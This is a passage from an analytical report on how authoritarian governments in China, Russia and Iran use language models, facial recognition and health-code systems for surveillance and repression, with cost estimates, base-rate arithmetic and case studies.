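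These operations were still labour-intensive, and some achieved very little. ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, but the operators went ahead without it. The most-watched of their videos that OpenAI found had four views by late November 2025. The episode shows that an American company can decline to help, but also that the police had other models to use.

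Much of the remaining evidence consists of plans. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user who wanted a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" Uyghurs. Another user wanted to publicize a tool for scanning foreign social media. Neither used ChatGPT for the monitoring itself, and OpenAI could not confirm that any agency had adopted either system. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes accounts, probably from China, that also sought help designing social media monitoring.

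Many Chinese police forces have announced that they use language models. In February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Hangzhou said it had added the model to its "City Brain", which combines data from cameras and city services. The police in Weiyuan county, in Gansu, said their DeepSeek system could analyse suspects' movements and vehicles. These announcements are good evidence that the police installed a model, but they include no figures on arrests, errors or time saved. ASPI thinks that generative AI in such systems is at an early stage.

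| Use of language models | Evidence | How much it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Censoring online content | Job advertisements, company documents, leaked prompts | Routine use, with people handling doubtful cases |
| Monitoring and profiling critics | Reports that a ChatGPT user asked to have edited | Probable use, on an unknown scale |
| Analysing police data | Announcements by cities and police forces | Installation, but no results |
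| Warning of Uyghur travel | A proposal drafted with ChatGPT | Only an idea |
| Writing opinion reports ten times faster | Advertising by the company Eefung | Only a sales claim |

Prosecutors may have gone further than the police. In 2023, Shanghai began training a model on more than 200,000 legal documents, and in 2025 it added DeepSeek. If the model recommends prison, a prosecutor who prefers probation has to explain why and fill in an approval form. Like the app in Xinjiang, this system helps superiors supervise officials. It also makes it more work for prosecutors to be lenient than to be severe.

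The models are weakest in some of the languages that the government most wants to monitor. ASPI found that DeepSeek and most other commercial models could not analyse Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean well enough, because companies earn little from such small markets. So the state is paying for special models for these languages, and companies still advertise for reviewers who can read Uyghur and Tibetan.

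The Chinese police have little or no lead over the public in AI models, because DeepSeek and Qwen are open-weight. Their advantage is their data and the people they can send to someone's home.

### What it would cost to read everything

Suppose a government wanted a language model to read 10,000 words a day from each of China's 1.4 billion people. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and English averages about 1.3 tokens per word. At that rate, the daily total of 14 trillion words is about 18 trillion tokens. At $0.10 per million tokens, reading them would cost $1.8 million a day, or roughly $660 million a year, which is 47 cents per person.

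In late 2025, DeepSeek listed its open-weight model V3.2 at a higher price, $0.28 per million input tokens and $0.42 per million output tokens. Reading everything at that price would cost about $1.9 billion a year, and having the model write 500 tokens a day about each person would add about $100 million. Prices change quickly, and each one-cent change in the price per million input tokens changes the annual bill by $66 million.

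Reading everything without a model would take about 117 million people with no days off, if each read 250 words a minute for eight hours, or 120,000 words a day. At the pay that ASPI found for junior reviewers, they would cost between $590 billion and $1.2 trillion a year, 300 to 600 times as much as the model. This drop in cost is the biggest change that language models bring to surveillance, and it doesn't require the world's best model.

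The government could also pay much less. Most people write far fewer than 10,000 words a day, and reading 500 words a day per person would cost around $100 million. Reading 10,000 words a day for only the 12.7 million people in Pei's upper estimate of the watchlists would cost less than $20 million. But limiting the reading to them would not address his main criticism, that the system cannot detect new threats, because those come from people who are not on the lists.

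The calculation leaves out limits on computing power and data collection. Reading everyone's messages would mean processing about 210 million tokens a second, and Chinese developers are short of chips. A government would also have to collect and store the text. Collection is fairly easy for posts and chats on Chinese platforms, and Tencent already sells software that can check workplace group chats. It is much harder for conversations at home, which would need microphones and transcription.

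Encryption keeps the police from reading some messages as they travel between phones. It didn't protect people in Xinjiang very well, because officers could search the phone itself and the platform treated simply having WhatsApp as suspicious. One woman told Human Rights Watch that the authorities sent her husband to a camp shortly after finding WhatsApp on his phone. Encryption probably protects people better where so many use it that the police can't question them all.

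The largest omission is the work of following up on flags. Suppose the model flags one person in a thousand each day, or 1.4 million people, most of them presumably harmless. If two officials spend half a day on each, as in the example from Xinjiang, the work will occupy 1.4 million officials every day. China has about one grid worker for every 1,000 people, so this would take all the working time of roughly the entire force. Even at a junior reviewer's top pay of $840 a month, these officials would cost about $14 billion a year, seven times as much as the reading.

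AI could also take over part of this work. A model could check a flag against other records before anyone leaves the office, or send an automatic warning by text message. If it halved the staff time that each target requires, the authorities could watch 2% of the population, about the share at which Pei expects the present system to fail, with the staff who now watch 1%. But officials would still have to make the arrests, and a government that cannot get its officials to visit targets in person will gain much less than China's does from using AI to read surveillance data.

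## China's health codes and the cost of errors

From early 2020 to December 2022, people in China had to show a coloured code on their phones to enter shops, offices, stations and often their own housing estates. A green code let them in. Yellow usually meant a week of quarantine, and red meant two. Officials had to find the people flagged by the Xinjiang platform, but a guard at a door could turn away anyone whose health code wasn't green. The code let the authorities steer the movements of most of the population. It also restricted a great many healthy people, and political scientists now cite it in a wider argument about how much errors limit AI's usefulness to autocrats.

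### How people got their colours

One of the first codes came from Hangzhou, where the internet company Alibaba is based. The city set up a task force on 6 February 2020 and launched its code five days later (Zhang, 2022, *Decoding China's COVID-19 Health Code Apps*). Alibaba supplied the algorithm and the city managed the database. All 31 provincial governments adopted a version within 39 days, and by December 2021 the codes had more than 900 million users.

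To get a code, people filled in a form with their identity number, symptoms, recent travel and any contact with infected people. The system compared their answers with official records. Hangzhou's system could draw on a national database of close contacts, the risk level of each district and phone locations from China's three big telecoms operators. Someone whose phone had been in an outbreak area could therefore get a red code without having reported anything. Governments did not publish the exact rules, and local officials could change the colour of a person's code. Most cities ran their own system, so a traveller might need several codes.

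A team from Hangzhou's police bureau built the first version of the health code, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Health QR Code*. The Irish Times' *Coronavirus*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes a piece of the software labelled "reportInfoAndLocationToPolice", which sent the user's location to a server.

The codes also needed a lot of manual work. For *Seeing Like a State, Enacting Like an Algorithm* (2021), Liu interviewed 38 users in the spring of 2020. One was a community worker who had to put up iron fences so that an old housing estate had an entrance to guard, and residents kept climbing over them. Guards waved through neighbours they knew, and at one Shanghai estate they let in anyone who spoke the local dialect. Some users showed screenshots of old green codes or made up their answers. A bus driver told one interviewee that he saw no point in checking,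 because people invented the information.

Most of China stayed largely free of COVID for about two years (Thornton 2023, *The A4 Movement*), but the government was also using lockdowns, mass testing and quarantine, so it is hard to say how much the codes contributed. They did not end the first wave. *Control Efficacy on COVID-19* (2020) estimates that in Zhejiang, Hangzhou's province, each infected person was already infecting fewer than one other on average by 24 January, 18 days before Hangzhou launched its code. The codes' main benefit probably came later, when they let cities reopen while restricting only some residents. Contact tracing could be very thorough while cases were few. *Development and utility of a close contact information management system* reports that by October 2021 Guangzhou had recorded 55,888 close contacts in a tracing system separate from the codes and had failed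 to reach only seven.

On 24 February 2020, officials said that 98.2% of Zhejiang's 50 million codes were green. That left about 900,000 people with yellow or red codes in a province with about 1,200 confirmed cases, or roughly 750 restricted people per case. These codes marked possible exposure rather than infection, so most were not mistakes in the ordinary sense. But the ratio shows how many people a government may have to restrict to find every case of something rare.

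Other red codes were wrong. A student in Tianjin, whom Liu calls Qiangzi, had not been anywhere risky when his code turned red in March 2020. The guard at his housing estate would not let him in, so he climbed the wall. His code turned green again at two in the morning, and nobody told him why. *Digital risk distribution and COVID-19* mentions that people asking for corrections overloaded the hotline.

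Officials often added restrictions of their own. When a journalist in Hubei, the province where the pandemic began, got a green code after a month's quarantine, the local government made him stay at home for another two weeks. Officials had reason to be cautious. By May 2022 the authorities had punished more than 4,000 of them over 51 outbreaks, according to a Bloomberg count that Thornton cites. An official who confined healthy people presumably ran a much smaller risk of punishment.

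### Red codes for bank customers

In April 2022 several rural banks in Henan province closed their online services, and customers lost access to their savings. Some of them arranged to gather in the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, on a Monday in June. When they scanned the QR codes posted at the city's stations and other public places, their health codes turned red. Global Times' *5 officials in C China's Henan punished for abusing the health code* (2022) reports that this also happened to people far away who scanned a Zhengzhou code they had been sent. One man's code turned red after he scanned a station exit code he had found in a chat group.

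The city's discipline inspectors counted 1,317 affected customers, 446 of them in Zhengzhou and 871 elsewhere. Feng Xianbin and Zhang Linlin, his deputy at the city's epidemic command centre, made the decision, according to China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*. Feng ran the centre's social governance department and was also a senior official in the party commission that oversees the police and courts. Two more officials and a manager at a city data company carried out the order. Feng lost his posts, Zhang got a serious warning and a demotion, and the other three received demerits.

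This was preventive repression, and it took only five people with access to a database to obstruct more than a thousand, many of whom had not even set out. The officials did not need to predict anything, because they were targeting customers of known banks. They also did not need a lead in AI, only control of a system that everybody already had to use, and they used it without authorisation from above.

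The tactic was hard to keep secret because the customers were already in touch with one another. When people in different provinces scanned the same code and their health codes all turned red, they could easily guess the reason. They complained online and to journalists, and the city announced an investigation within days. The red codes also did not keep everyone away. Police removed customers who had reached the city and sent them home, according to the journalist Zhang in *China officials who abused health codes to stop bank protests punished*. In July some customers' codes turned red again, as Feng (2022) reported in *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan’s Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again*. A protest over the frozen accounts went ahead that month anyway and ended in violence.

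### The White Paper protests

On 24 November 2022 a fire in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed more than ten people in a block of flats. The building had been under lockdown for over a hundred days, although the authorities classed the area as low-risk. Thornton writes that somebody had welded the exits shut from outside, but officials denied this. Vigils and marches followed in at least 39 cities and on more than 200 campuses. After a student in Nanjing held up a blank sheet of paper, crowds elsewhere copied her, and the protests became known as the White Paper movement. Some people in Shanghai called for Xi Jinping and the Communist Party to step down.

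Thornton argues that the government, by imposing much the same restrictions everywhere, helped to give the same complaint to factory workers, students and middle-class residents who had never organised together. In the threshold models, detaining a few instigators helps the police least in this situation.

The government gave way on the restrictions within two weeks. New guidelines on 7 December ended health-code checks in most public places, though hospitals, schools and care homes kept them. Pei (2023), in *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid*, thinks that the economic damage and the fast-spreading Omicron variant mattered more than the protests. Xi had also secured a third term in October, and the party had begun to relax the rules on 10 November. In Pei's view, the protests turned a gradual exit into a sudden one. ChinaSource's *The Collapse of Zero-COVID* instead attributes the rush to local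 officials who took Beijing's signals further than it intended. The country was badly prepared. China's chief epidemiologist reportedly estimated that 80% of the population caught the virus between early December and mid-January.

Meanwhile the police were tracing the protesters. Deccan Herald's *How China's police used phones and faces to track protesters* describes a man in his twenties who wore a balaclava and goggles to a protest in Beijing, and changed his jacket in some bushes to lose the officers who seemed to be following him. The police rang him the next day to say his phone had been in the area, and twenty minutes later three officers knocked on his door. The article also describes a man whom the police identified by his face. In Mizzima's *China police deploy high-tech tools to crush protests*, a human rights lawyer says Beijing police may also have used records of health-code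 scans.

Most of the people the police traced received only a warning. Richardson (2025), in *China's 'White Paper' Protests*, puts the known arrests at more than 100, but the true number is still unknown. Chen Pinlin, who had filmed the protests, was sentenced to more than three years. Kamile Wayit, a Uyghur student, was sentenced to three years after sharing a video of the protests, according to Human Rights Watch's *The Legacy of the White Paper Protests* (2025).

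Records of which phones connected to which mast are imprecise, and must have led the police to some people who were only walking past. A researcher quoted in DW's *China fights lockdown protests by targeting smartphones* says this hardly matters if the aim is to intimidate people rather than convict them in court. The police could phone people on weaker evidence than they would need to imprison them. Identifying protesters was also easier than predicting a protest, because a large share of the phones near a demonstration belong to demonstrators.

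### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that errors permanently limit what AI can do for autocrats. A system that predicts who is dangerous gives each person a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the police will act. Lowering the threshold helps the police catch more of their real opponents, but they also catch more harmless people, who may become opponents as a result. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this tradeoff the autocrat's calibration dilemma. They think it produces "threshold whiplash", in which governments tighten control, provoke anger and then abruptly loosen it.

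They give three reasons why better AI will not help. First, real threats are so rare that even a very accurate system will mostly flag harmless people. Second, citizens adapt, for example by using coded language or leaving their phones at home, so a model trained on last year's behaviour goes out of date. Third, officials distort the data by hiding unrest when their superiors want stability and exaggerating threats when their superiors want vigilance. The companies that sell the systems also overstate how well they work.

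China's zero-COVID policy is the theory's main example, but it fits only loosely. Officials deliberately turned the Henan codes red, so those were not prediction errors. Officials also kept the building in Urumqi locked down even though their own system rated the area low-risk. The policy failed largely because Omicron spread despite it, which no choice of threshold would have prevented. The evidence on officials is much better. The health ministry reported 4,128 cases on 23 December 2022, a day it later identified as the peak of a wave that infected most of the country.

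### Can better AI reduce the errors?

The base rate is the share of a population that has the trait a system is looking for. In Anastasopoulos and Lian's example, ten people in a million are real threats. A test that is right 99% of the time, for threats and harmless people alike, will correctly flag about ten people and wrongly flag about 10,000. Only about one flagged person in a thousand is a threat. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events." Accuracy is a poor guide here because a system that never flagged anyone would be right 99.999% of the time.

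But the arithmetic depends on how good the test is and where the threshold lies. Suppose the scores of harmless people and of threats each follow a bell curve, with averages 4.65 standard deviations apart. A threshold halfway between the averages gives the 99% test. The table shows what happens as the police raise the threshold, both for this test and for a better one with averages six standard deviations apart.

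| Harmless people flagged | Threats caught by the 99% system | Threats caught by the better system |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 9.4 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 8.2 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 8.9 |

Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that the trade-off never disappears, since in both columns the police miss more threats as they flag fewer harmless people. With the better system, though, they can cut false flags from 10,000 to 100 and miss hardly any more threats. Real scores probably contain more outliers than a bell curve, so the bottom rows overstate how well the police would do.

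The police can also test people again. If a second test is equally good and its errors have nothing to do with those of the first, it will wrongly flag only 1% of the 10,000 harmless people who are left. After k such tests, the expected numbers still under suspicion are

threats: 10 × 0.99^k

harmless people: 999,990 × 0.01^k

| Tests | Threats still flagged | Harmless people still flagged | Share of flagged people who are threats |
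|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 9.8 | 100 | 9% |
| 3 | 9.7 | 1 | 91% |

Doctors do much the same when they follow a cheap screening test with a more careful one. Each later test covers far fewer people, so it can be much more thorough. If an AI model read 100,000 words about each of the 10,000 or so people whom the first test flagged, it would cost under $400 at the DeepSeek price used earlier for reading everyone's messages. One person would need more than 8,000 working days to read as much. Anastasopoulos and Lian warn that human checks create a backlog that cancels out the speed of AI. Cheap, capable models weaken this part of their argument most.

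### Why three tests are rarely independent

The calculation for repeated tests assumes that the tests' errors are independent. One of Liu's interviewees, a law student, had had a sore throat and a cough for months before she filled in the health-code form. More questionnaires about symptoms would have flagged her again, however good the software that processed them, but a laboratory test would probably have cleared her. Similarly, three AI models that read the same messages may all wrongly flag a history teacher who often writes about the 1989 protests.

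Suppose that a fifth of the 10,000 false flags come from something that every test misreads in the same way. About 2,000 harmless people will remain under suspicion however many tests the police add. The police need new evidence, such as bank records or an interview, to correct these errors. A better model cannot supply that evidence by itself, though it can get more out of existing evidence, for instance by noticing that the teacher is preparing lessons. But where the files contain nothing that separates a harmless person from a dangerous one, a lead in AI helps little compared with better access to data.

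The law student hid her symptoms because she expected the system to misjudge her. Real opponents have more reason to hide. If they learn to look harmless and each test catches only 60% of them, only about two of the ten will be caught by all three tests in a row. Repeating tests therefore protects harmless people but misses opponents who hide well.

Hiding from surveillance also hampers the opposition. After the White Paper protests, many participants deleted foreign apps such as Telegram, which they had used to coordinate. People who leave their phones at home and avoid group chats are harder to find, but they also have more trouble recruiting strangers or learning how many others are angry. Anastasopoulos and Lian count such adaptation as a failure of surveillance, but it may be a partial success for a government that mainly wants to prevent large protests.

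The word "threat" is the vaguest part of the example. A laboratory can check whether someone has a virus, but nobody can check whether a person the police detained in advance would have led a protest. The police therefore can't learn how accurate their system is, and a developer can't easily train a model to do better. What counts as a threat also depends on who is judging. The bank customers wanted their savings back and were hardly a danger to the Communist Party, but a protest in Zhengzhou would have embarrassed the officials responsible for order there.

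The base rate is less of a problem when a government defines its targets broadly. If the police want to watch everyone who might join a protest, and 10,000 people in a population of one million would, then half of the people flagged by a 99% accurate test are people the police were looking for. A government that doesn't mind frightening the other half may not see these errors as a reason to hold back.

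A government should care to some extent about punishing the wrong people, because people obey partly in order to be left alone. If the police are about as likely to punish those who keep quiet as those who protest, keeping quiet offers little protection. This part of Anastasopoulos and Lian's argument holds however cheap AI becomes. It applies most to severe punishments, since a mistaken prison sentence may turn a whole family against the government, while a mistaken phone call loses it little goodwill.

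Their point about officials is also still partly true. AI can compare a local report with hospital records or phone data to catch some lies, but it can't give a ruler information that nobody recorded. The people who have to act on a flag can also still shirk or disobey, as Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*. The guards in Shanghai who let people through for speaking the right dialect did this on a small scale.

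## Russia and Iran: repression without a lead in AI

Neither Russia nor Iran has built a frontier model, but both governments have bought facial recognition that Russian companies developed in the 2010s. Police in Moscow have used it to stop known critics in the metro before they could reach a protest. Iran's system had more gaps. When millions of people protested against the government in January 2026, security forces killed thousands, then used surveillance to look for other protesters.

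### How Moscow's cameras find a face

In 2017 Moscow had about 160,000 cameras, of which just over 3,000 used facial recognition. By September 2020 all of the city's roughly 175,000 cameras had it, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), and by 2022 there were more than 220,000 cameras. *Surveillance of the population*, by the EU's asylum agency (EUAA), cites a Russian ministry figure from 2024 that only a third of cameras are connected to facial recognition, though this may refer to the whole country.

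Facial recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, and two photographs of the same person give similar lists. Cameras at the metro gates photograph passengers, and a computer compares each face with a database. If a passenger looks similar enough to somebody on a watchlist, the police get an alert. For the Reuters investigation *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent*, Masri interviewed 29 people whom the police had stopped in metro stations. Officers had reached them within seconds or minutes.

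The number of false alarms depends on how many people the police are looking for. On average it is

P × N × f

where P is the number of passengers, N is the number of people on the watchlist, and f is the chance that the software confuses two strangers. Suppose seven million passengers pass the gates each day and f is one in ten million. A watchlist of 1,000 activists then produces about 700 false alarms a day, which officers can settle by looking at passports. A list of 100,000 people produces about 70,000, which is far too many. Better software reduces f, so it lets the police search for more people at once. To look for a few hundred known protesters, they can probably manage with software that is several years old.

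### Detentions on the way to a protest

At first the Moscow police used the cameras mostly to find people after demonstrations. Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 court cases and found that the cameras had played an important part in hundreds of arrests, most of them in 2021. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the police also began using them for preventive repression.

Andrey Chernyshov, a bank employee, stood alone in Pushkin Square in the spring of 2022 with a poster against the war. A little over a week later, police stopped him in the metro on his way to a protest and told him that the system had flagged him for his activism. They released him after a few hours, then detained him on his way home. They detained him again in June, August and September, and he eventually left the country.

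The monitoring group OVD-Info recorded at least 141 such preventive detentions in 2022. Reuters' *Preventive detentions using facial recognition in 2022* shows that 37 took place on 9 May, when Russia celebrates its victory over Nazi Germany, and 43 on 12 June, its national day. More than half therefore took place on two holidays when the authorities expected protests. By August 2023, OVD-Info (2023) knew of 595 cases in which the authorities had used facial recognition in any way against dissenters.

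The police charged none of the 29 people whom Masri interviewed. At least 12 had to sign a document before their release, either promising not to protest or acknowledging a warning. Most had protested before, and the cameras recognised them correctly, but the police could not tell from the cameras where they were going. On the day of their detention, some were commuting, one man was taking his family to the theatre, and a woman was taking her mother to the doctor.

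In the threshold model, people willing to picket alone are the instigators, so detaining a few dozen of them on the right day might prevent a much larger crowd, though nobody has shown that it did. Protesting publicly against the war could also bring a prison sentence of up to 15 years, which must have deterred many people who had never heard of the watchlist.

### Where the software and chips came from

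Moscow's contracts list software from three Russian companies, NtechLab, VisionLabs and Tevian, and one Belarusian company, Synesis. Russia was not obviously behind in facial recognition. NtechLab won $40,000 in contests run by an arm of American intelligence in 2017 and 2019, and all four companies entered their software in facial-recognition tests run by a US government institute.

NtechLab, VisionLabs and Synesis had all used American processors, the first two from Nvidia and Synesis from Intel. Both chipmakers say they stopped all shipments to Russia in March 2022. But customs records show that at least 129 shipments of Nvidia products reached Russia through third parties between April and October of that year.

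In July 2023 the European Union imposed sanctions on NtechLab and Tevian because the Russian authorities had used the companies' technology for arbitrary arrests, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Online gig work is feeding Russia’s surveillance machine* (2024). Such sanctions may slow new purchases, but they have little effect on what the police already own. NtechLab says its customers run the software themselves.

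### The Glukhin judgment

On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. The police found pictures of him on a public Telegram channel the next day, and by 26 August they had his name and address. On 30 August they arrested him in a metro station. Glukhin says they told him the metro's cameras had identified him. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283, for not notifying the authorities of a solo demonstration using a "quickly (de)assembled object".

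Glukhin could not prove that the police had used facial recognition, since Russian law did not require them to keep a record of it. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that they had, because the pictures contained nothing that identified him, the police had found his name in less than two days, and the government offered no other explanation. If the court had required direct proof, a government could have defeated almost any such complaint by keeping no records.

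In July 2023 the judges ruled unanimously that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to freedom of expression and to respect for his private life. They held that live facial recognition, which searches for people as they walk past a camera, needs the highest level of justification. Glukhin had committed only a minor offence and had endangered nobody. Russian law also let the police process people's biometric data for any offence. The court awarded him €9,800, plus €6,400 in costs.

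The judges ruled only on Glukhin's case and did not ban facial recognition. They acknowledged that the fight against terrorism and organised crime depends heavily on modern identification methods. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that the ruling sets a precedent for the countries that still belong to the European human rights system. Russia left that system in September 2022, six months after its government stopped communicating with the court about the case.

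### Moscow since the judgment

The police have kept finding new uses for the cameras. They detained several mourners after opposition leader Alexei Navalny's funeral in March 2024, reportedly having identified them from camera footage or online videos. In October 2025 they used facial recognition to detain men contesting their conscription, according to a rights group cited in The Moscow Times' *Moscow Using Facial Recognition to Detain Men Challenging Military Conscription* (2025). They took one of the men, a 19-year-old, from the metro to a conscription centre that was reportedly holding about 20 others.

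Most of the system's work is probably ordinary policing. In August 2026 Moscow's mayor, Sergei Sobyanin, said that Sfera, the system used in the metro, operated in 60 Russian regions and had led to the detention of more than 30,000 wanted criminals in a year (Vesti.ru's *Собянин сообщил о 30 тысячах задержанных благодаря системе распознавания лиц*). Sobyanin was leading the ruling party's election list, so he had an incentive to praise the system. But if his figure is roughly right, Sfera led to about 200 times as many detentions of wanted criminals in a year as the preventive detentions OVD-Info recorded in 2022. A city that has paid for such a system to catch criminals can add a few hundred activists to the watchlist at almost no extra cost.

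Protest has become rarer. The police made about a third as many arrests at protests in 2025 as in 2024, and fewer than in any other year of the war, according to OVD-Info's *Repression in Russia in 2025* (2026). This decline is only weak evidence that the cameras work, because other changes could also explain it. The average sentence in political cases rose from six years in 2021 to eight in 2025, and many of the people most likely to protest have left Russia.

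The Moscow police also still use much cruder methods. On 4 October 2026 they broke up an authorised Communist Party rally after people chanted against the ruling party and shouted "Down with the tsar". The Moscow Times' *В Москве арестовали еще трех задержанных после согласованного митинга КПРФ* (2026) reports that a court then jailed three participants for 10 to 15 days. On 7 November, ten police vans drove up to a small park in the city centre and officers loaded young people into them. Meduza's *Moscow police call a weekend sweep of hundreds of young people* (2026) puts the number detained at 150 to 200, though some reports say 300. The police called this a preventive measure, but witnesses said officers were taking "anyone and everyone". Some of those detained said officers had pressed them to sign army contracts, so the aim may have been recruitment as much as deterrence, and neither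 requires identifying people by their faces.

### Cameras and apps against unveiled women

In September 2022 Mahsa Amini died after Iran's morality police arrested her over her headscarf, and nationwide protests followed. Street patrols had become a political liability, so the authorities turned to cameras, phones and databases to enforce the dress code.

The research group Holistic Resilience's *Policymaking and Institutional Mapping of “Surveillance and Interception” on Citizens* (2025) describes a patchwork of Chinese cameras, trial versions of Iranian software, and national databases that connect people to their phones, SIM cards and identity cards. If officials can link an unveiled woman to a phone number or a car, they can text her a warning without confronting her in the street.

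Much of the detection depends on people. Police officers and members of the public can use the Nazer app to report a car in which they have seen a woman with uncovered hair. They enter the number plate, place and time, and the system sends a warning to the registered owner, who may be fined or temporarily lose the car. In September 2024 the authorities extended the app to taxis, ambulances and public transport, according to the Stimson Center's *Resisting Iran's High-Tech War on Women*. Nazer works without facial recognition, but owners can be punished even if they weren't in the car.

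Many women kept defying the code, and Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the cameras were already failing to stop them before the uprising of 2026. In October 2025 a United Nations investigator described reports that the authorities had closed businesses for serving unveiled women and that the morality police had recently returned to the streets (OHCHR (2025)). The return of the patrols suggests that the government's text messages were not working. The messages took little effort to send, but carrying out a threat meant impounding someone's car or shutting someone's shop.

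Sources disagree about how much facial recognition Iran had. In December 2025 Holistic Resilience judged that a full system was technically out of reach. Three months later, Abdelilah and Métézeau (2026) used leaked documents in *Eyes of Iran* to show that Iranian companies had secretly bought NtechLab's FindFace software from 2019 onwards. The customers included contractors for the intelligence ministry and for the Revolutionary Guards, the military force that protects the regime.

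These accounts are compatible. A 2021 contract covered live recognition on 200 cameras, while Moscow had about 220,000 cameras a year later. A 2020 contract covered searches of recorded video, with a capacity of 100 million faces. Iran could therefore search recordings for a face long before it could follow people across a city, though it may have bought other licences that did not leak.

### The uprising of January 2026

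The protests began in Tehran's Grand Bazaar on 28 December 2025. They were modest at first and concerned economic hardship, but soon became a movement against the Islamic Republic, according to The Algemeiner's *Iran Rounds Up Thousands in Mass Arrest Campaign After Crushing Unrest* (2026). Anastasopoulos and Lian describe them as the largest since 1979, with millions taking part across all 31 provinces.

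On 8 January, protests and strikes spread more widely than before. By ten that evening the internet was down across the country, according to Iran Human Rights' *Internet Blackout Amid Growing Iran Protests* (2026). By then the group had verified the deaths of 51 protesters since December. Security forces with assault rifles and machine guns killed thousands more, mainly on 8 and 9 January. Amnesty International's *Right to Protest* calls January the deadliest period of repression in the organisation's decades of research on Iran.

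Estimates of the number of people killed in Iran's protests range from about 3,100 to over 30,000 (Salari, *Iran protests death toll could surpass 30,000, reports claim*, 2026). The European Conservative's *Human Rights Group* gives the official figure. Iran Human Rights gives its own count and several others in *At Least 3,428 Protesters Killed in Iran; Serious Risk of Protester Executions*. The British government's *Country bulletin Iran* cites a human rights news agency whose figures match those of HRANA, an activist-run agency in the United States.

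| Who gives the figure | Deaths | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian government | 3,117 | Protesters, bystanders and security forces |
| Iran Human Rights | At least 3,428 | Protesters only |
| HRANA, 28 January | 6,221 | Confirmed deaths, 5,858 of them protesters, with 17,091 more under investigation |
| Iran International, an opposition broadcaster | Over 12,000 | 8 and 9 January only |
| CBS News | About 20,000 | Reports from two sources inside Iran |
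| Early estimates cited by Abdelilah and Métézeau | Over 30,000 | 48 hours in January |

The lower counts leave out unconfirmed deaths, and confirming deaths was very hard during a shutdown of almost three weeks. The highest counts rely on sources that outsiders can't check. If HRANA confirmed every case it was investigating, its total would be about 23,300. The government, which had the strongest reason to understate the toll, still admitted to more than 3,000 deaths.

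Surveillance seems to have played a supporting role during the protests. Gulf News' *Drones, automation and speed* describes drones that the authorities used to identify people shouting slogans from their homes. The cybersecurity researcher Nima Fatemi assumes FindFace was used, but told Abdelilah and Métézeau that nobody could verify this. Some protesters clearly thought the cameras were dangerous. In the town of Shirvan, a hooded man climbed a pole and knocked one down while the crowd cheered.

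The shutdown was a blunt alternative to surveillance. It made it harder for protesters to coordinate and for news of the killings to get out, but it also cut off posts and messages that might have shown the police who was organising. A government that could reliably identify the organisers would have had less need to disconnect everybody else.

Once the streets were empty, the authorities used their data much more. They texted people that their "presence at illegal gatherings" was on record, and some people lost the use of their SIM cards (CircleID's *Iran Expands Digital Dragnet After Crushing Protests*). Interrogators questioned suspected protesters for hours on the basis of facial recognition and phone data, according to Iranians and a government security official cited in The Irish Times' *Iran turns to digital surveillance tools to track down protesters* (2026). Investigators also went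 through footage from street cameras, shops and drones to trace people to their homes and workplaces, an activist says in The Standard's *Iranian security use dragnet spanning the entire country to arrest protesters*.

HRANA counted 42,324 arrests by 28 January, or about one for every fifty protesters if two million people protested. Plainclothes officers made thousands of them. It is unclear how many of all the arrests involved any technology.

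### Who sells these systems

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), Beraja and colleagues counted 201 export deals for facial recognition by Chinese companies and 128 by American ones. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy from China, especially in years of unrest. They found no such pattern in purchases from the United States. This resembles their result for Chinese police, who also bought more after unrest. The study doesn't show that the technology kept the buyers in power.

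The sale of FindFace to Iran suggests that counts of known deals miss some of the most important ones. The buyers used shell companies and avoided public tenders. NtechLab now advertises 400 major customers in 34 countries, but its website does not mention Iran. Russia has also extended its system to Kyrgyzstan, whose participation became known in the spring of 2023, according to OVD-Info.

The software was cheap. The 2021 contract for 200 live cameras was worth about €180,000, or €900 per camera, and the licence had no time limit. The United States blacklisted NtechLab in December 2024, years after Iran bought the software. An American company that rents out a frontier model can close a customer's account, but a seller has much less control over a program that runs on the buyer's own computers.

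### Would better AI have stopped the uprising?

Some people think that stronger AI would have let Iran's rulers stop the protests before they grew. Dergacheva (2026), in *How Authoritarian States Are Building an International Market for Digital Surveillance*, considers the ability to suppress any protest the main danger of AI in authoritarian states. In Iran, the huge crowds of 8 January came 11 days after the first protests in the bazaar. With a language model reading messages and a dense network of cameras, the police might have found the people planning strikes and detained them in the first week. Iran's surveillance system was patchy, so its failure to stop the protests doesn't show whether a stronger system could have.

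Anastasopoulos and Lian think better AI would not have helped, because of the calibration dilemma and because recognising a known person is a different task from picking out a dangerous stranger. Moscow's police were recognising known people. They had a short list of people who had already protested, and few others were ready to take their place. In Iran, most of the January protesters had presumably never been on a list. The government also knew about the bazaar protests from the start, so a lack of warning was not its main problem. Detaining a few instigators would probably have achieved little, because so many people were angry about the same things.

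China's White Paper protests are a better test of strong surveillance. Chinese police had far more cameras and data than Iran's. They still did not prevent the protests, but they could trace protesters afterwards instead of shooting at crowds. China's government could also give in on the lockdowns, while Iran's protesters wanted to remove their rulers. Better technology might therefore have let Iran make more arrests and kill fewer people, without preventing the uprising.

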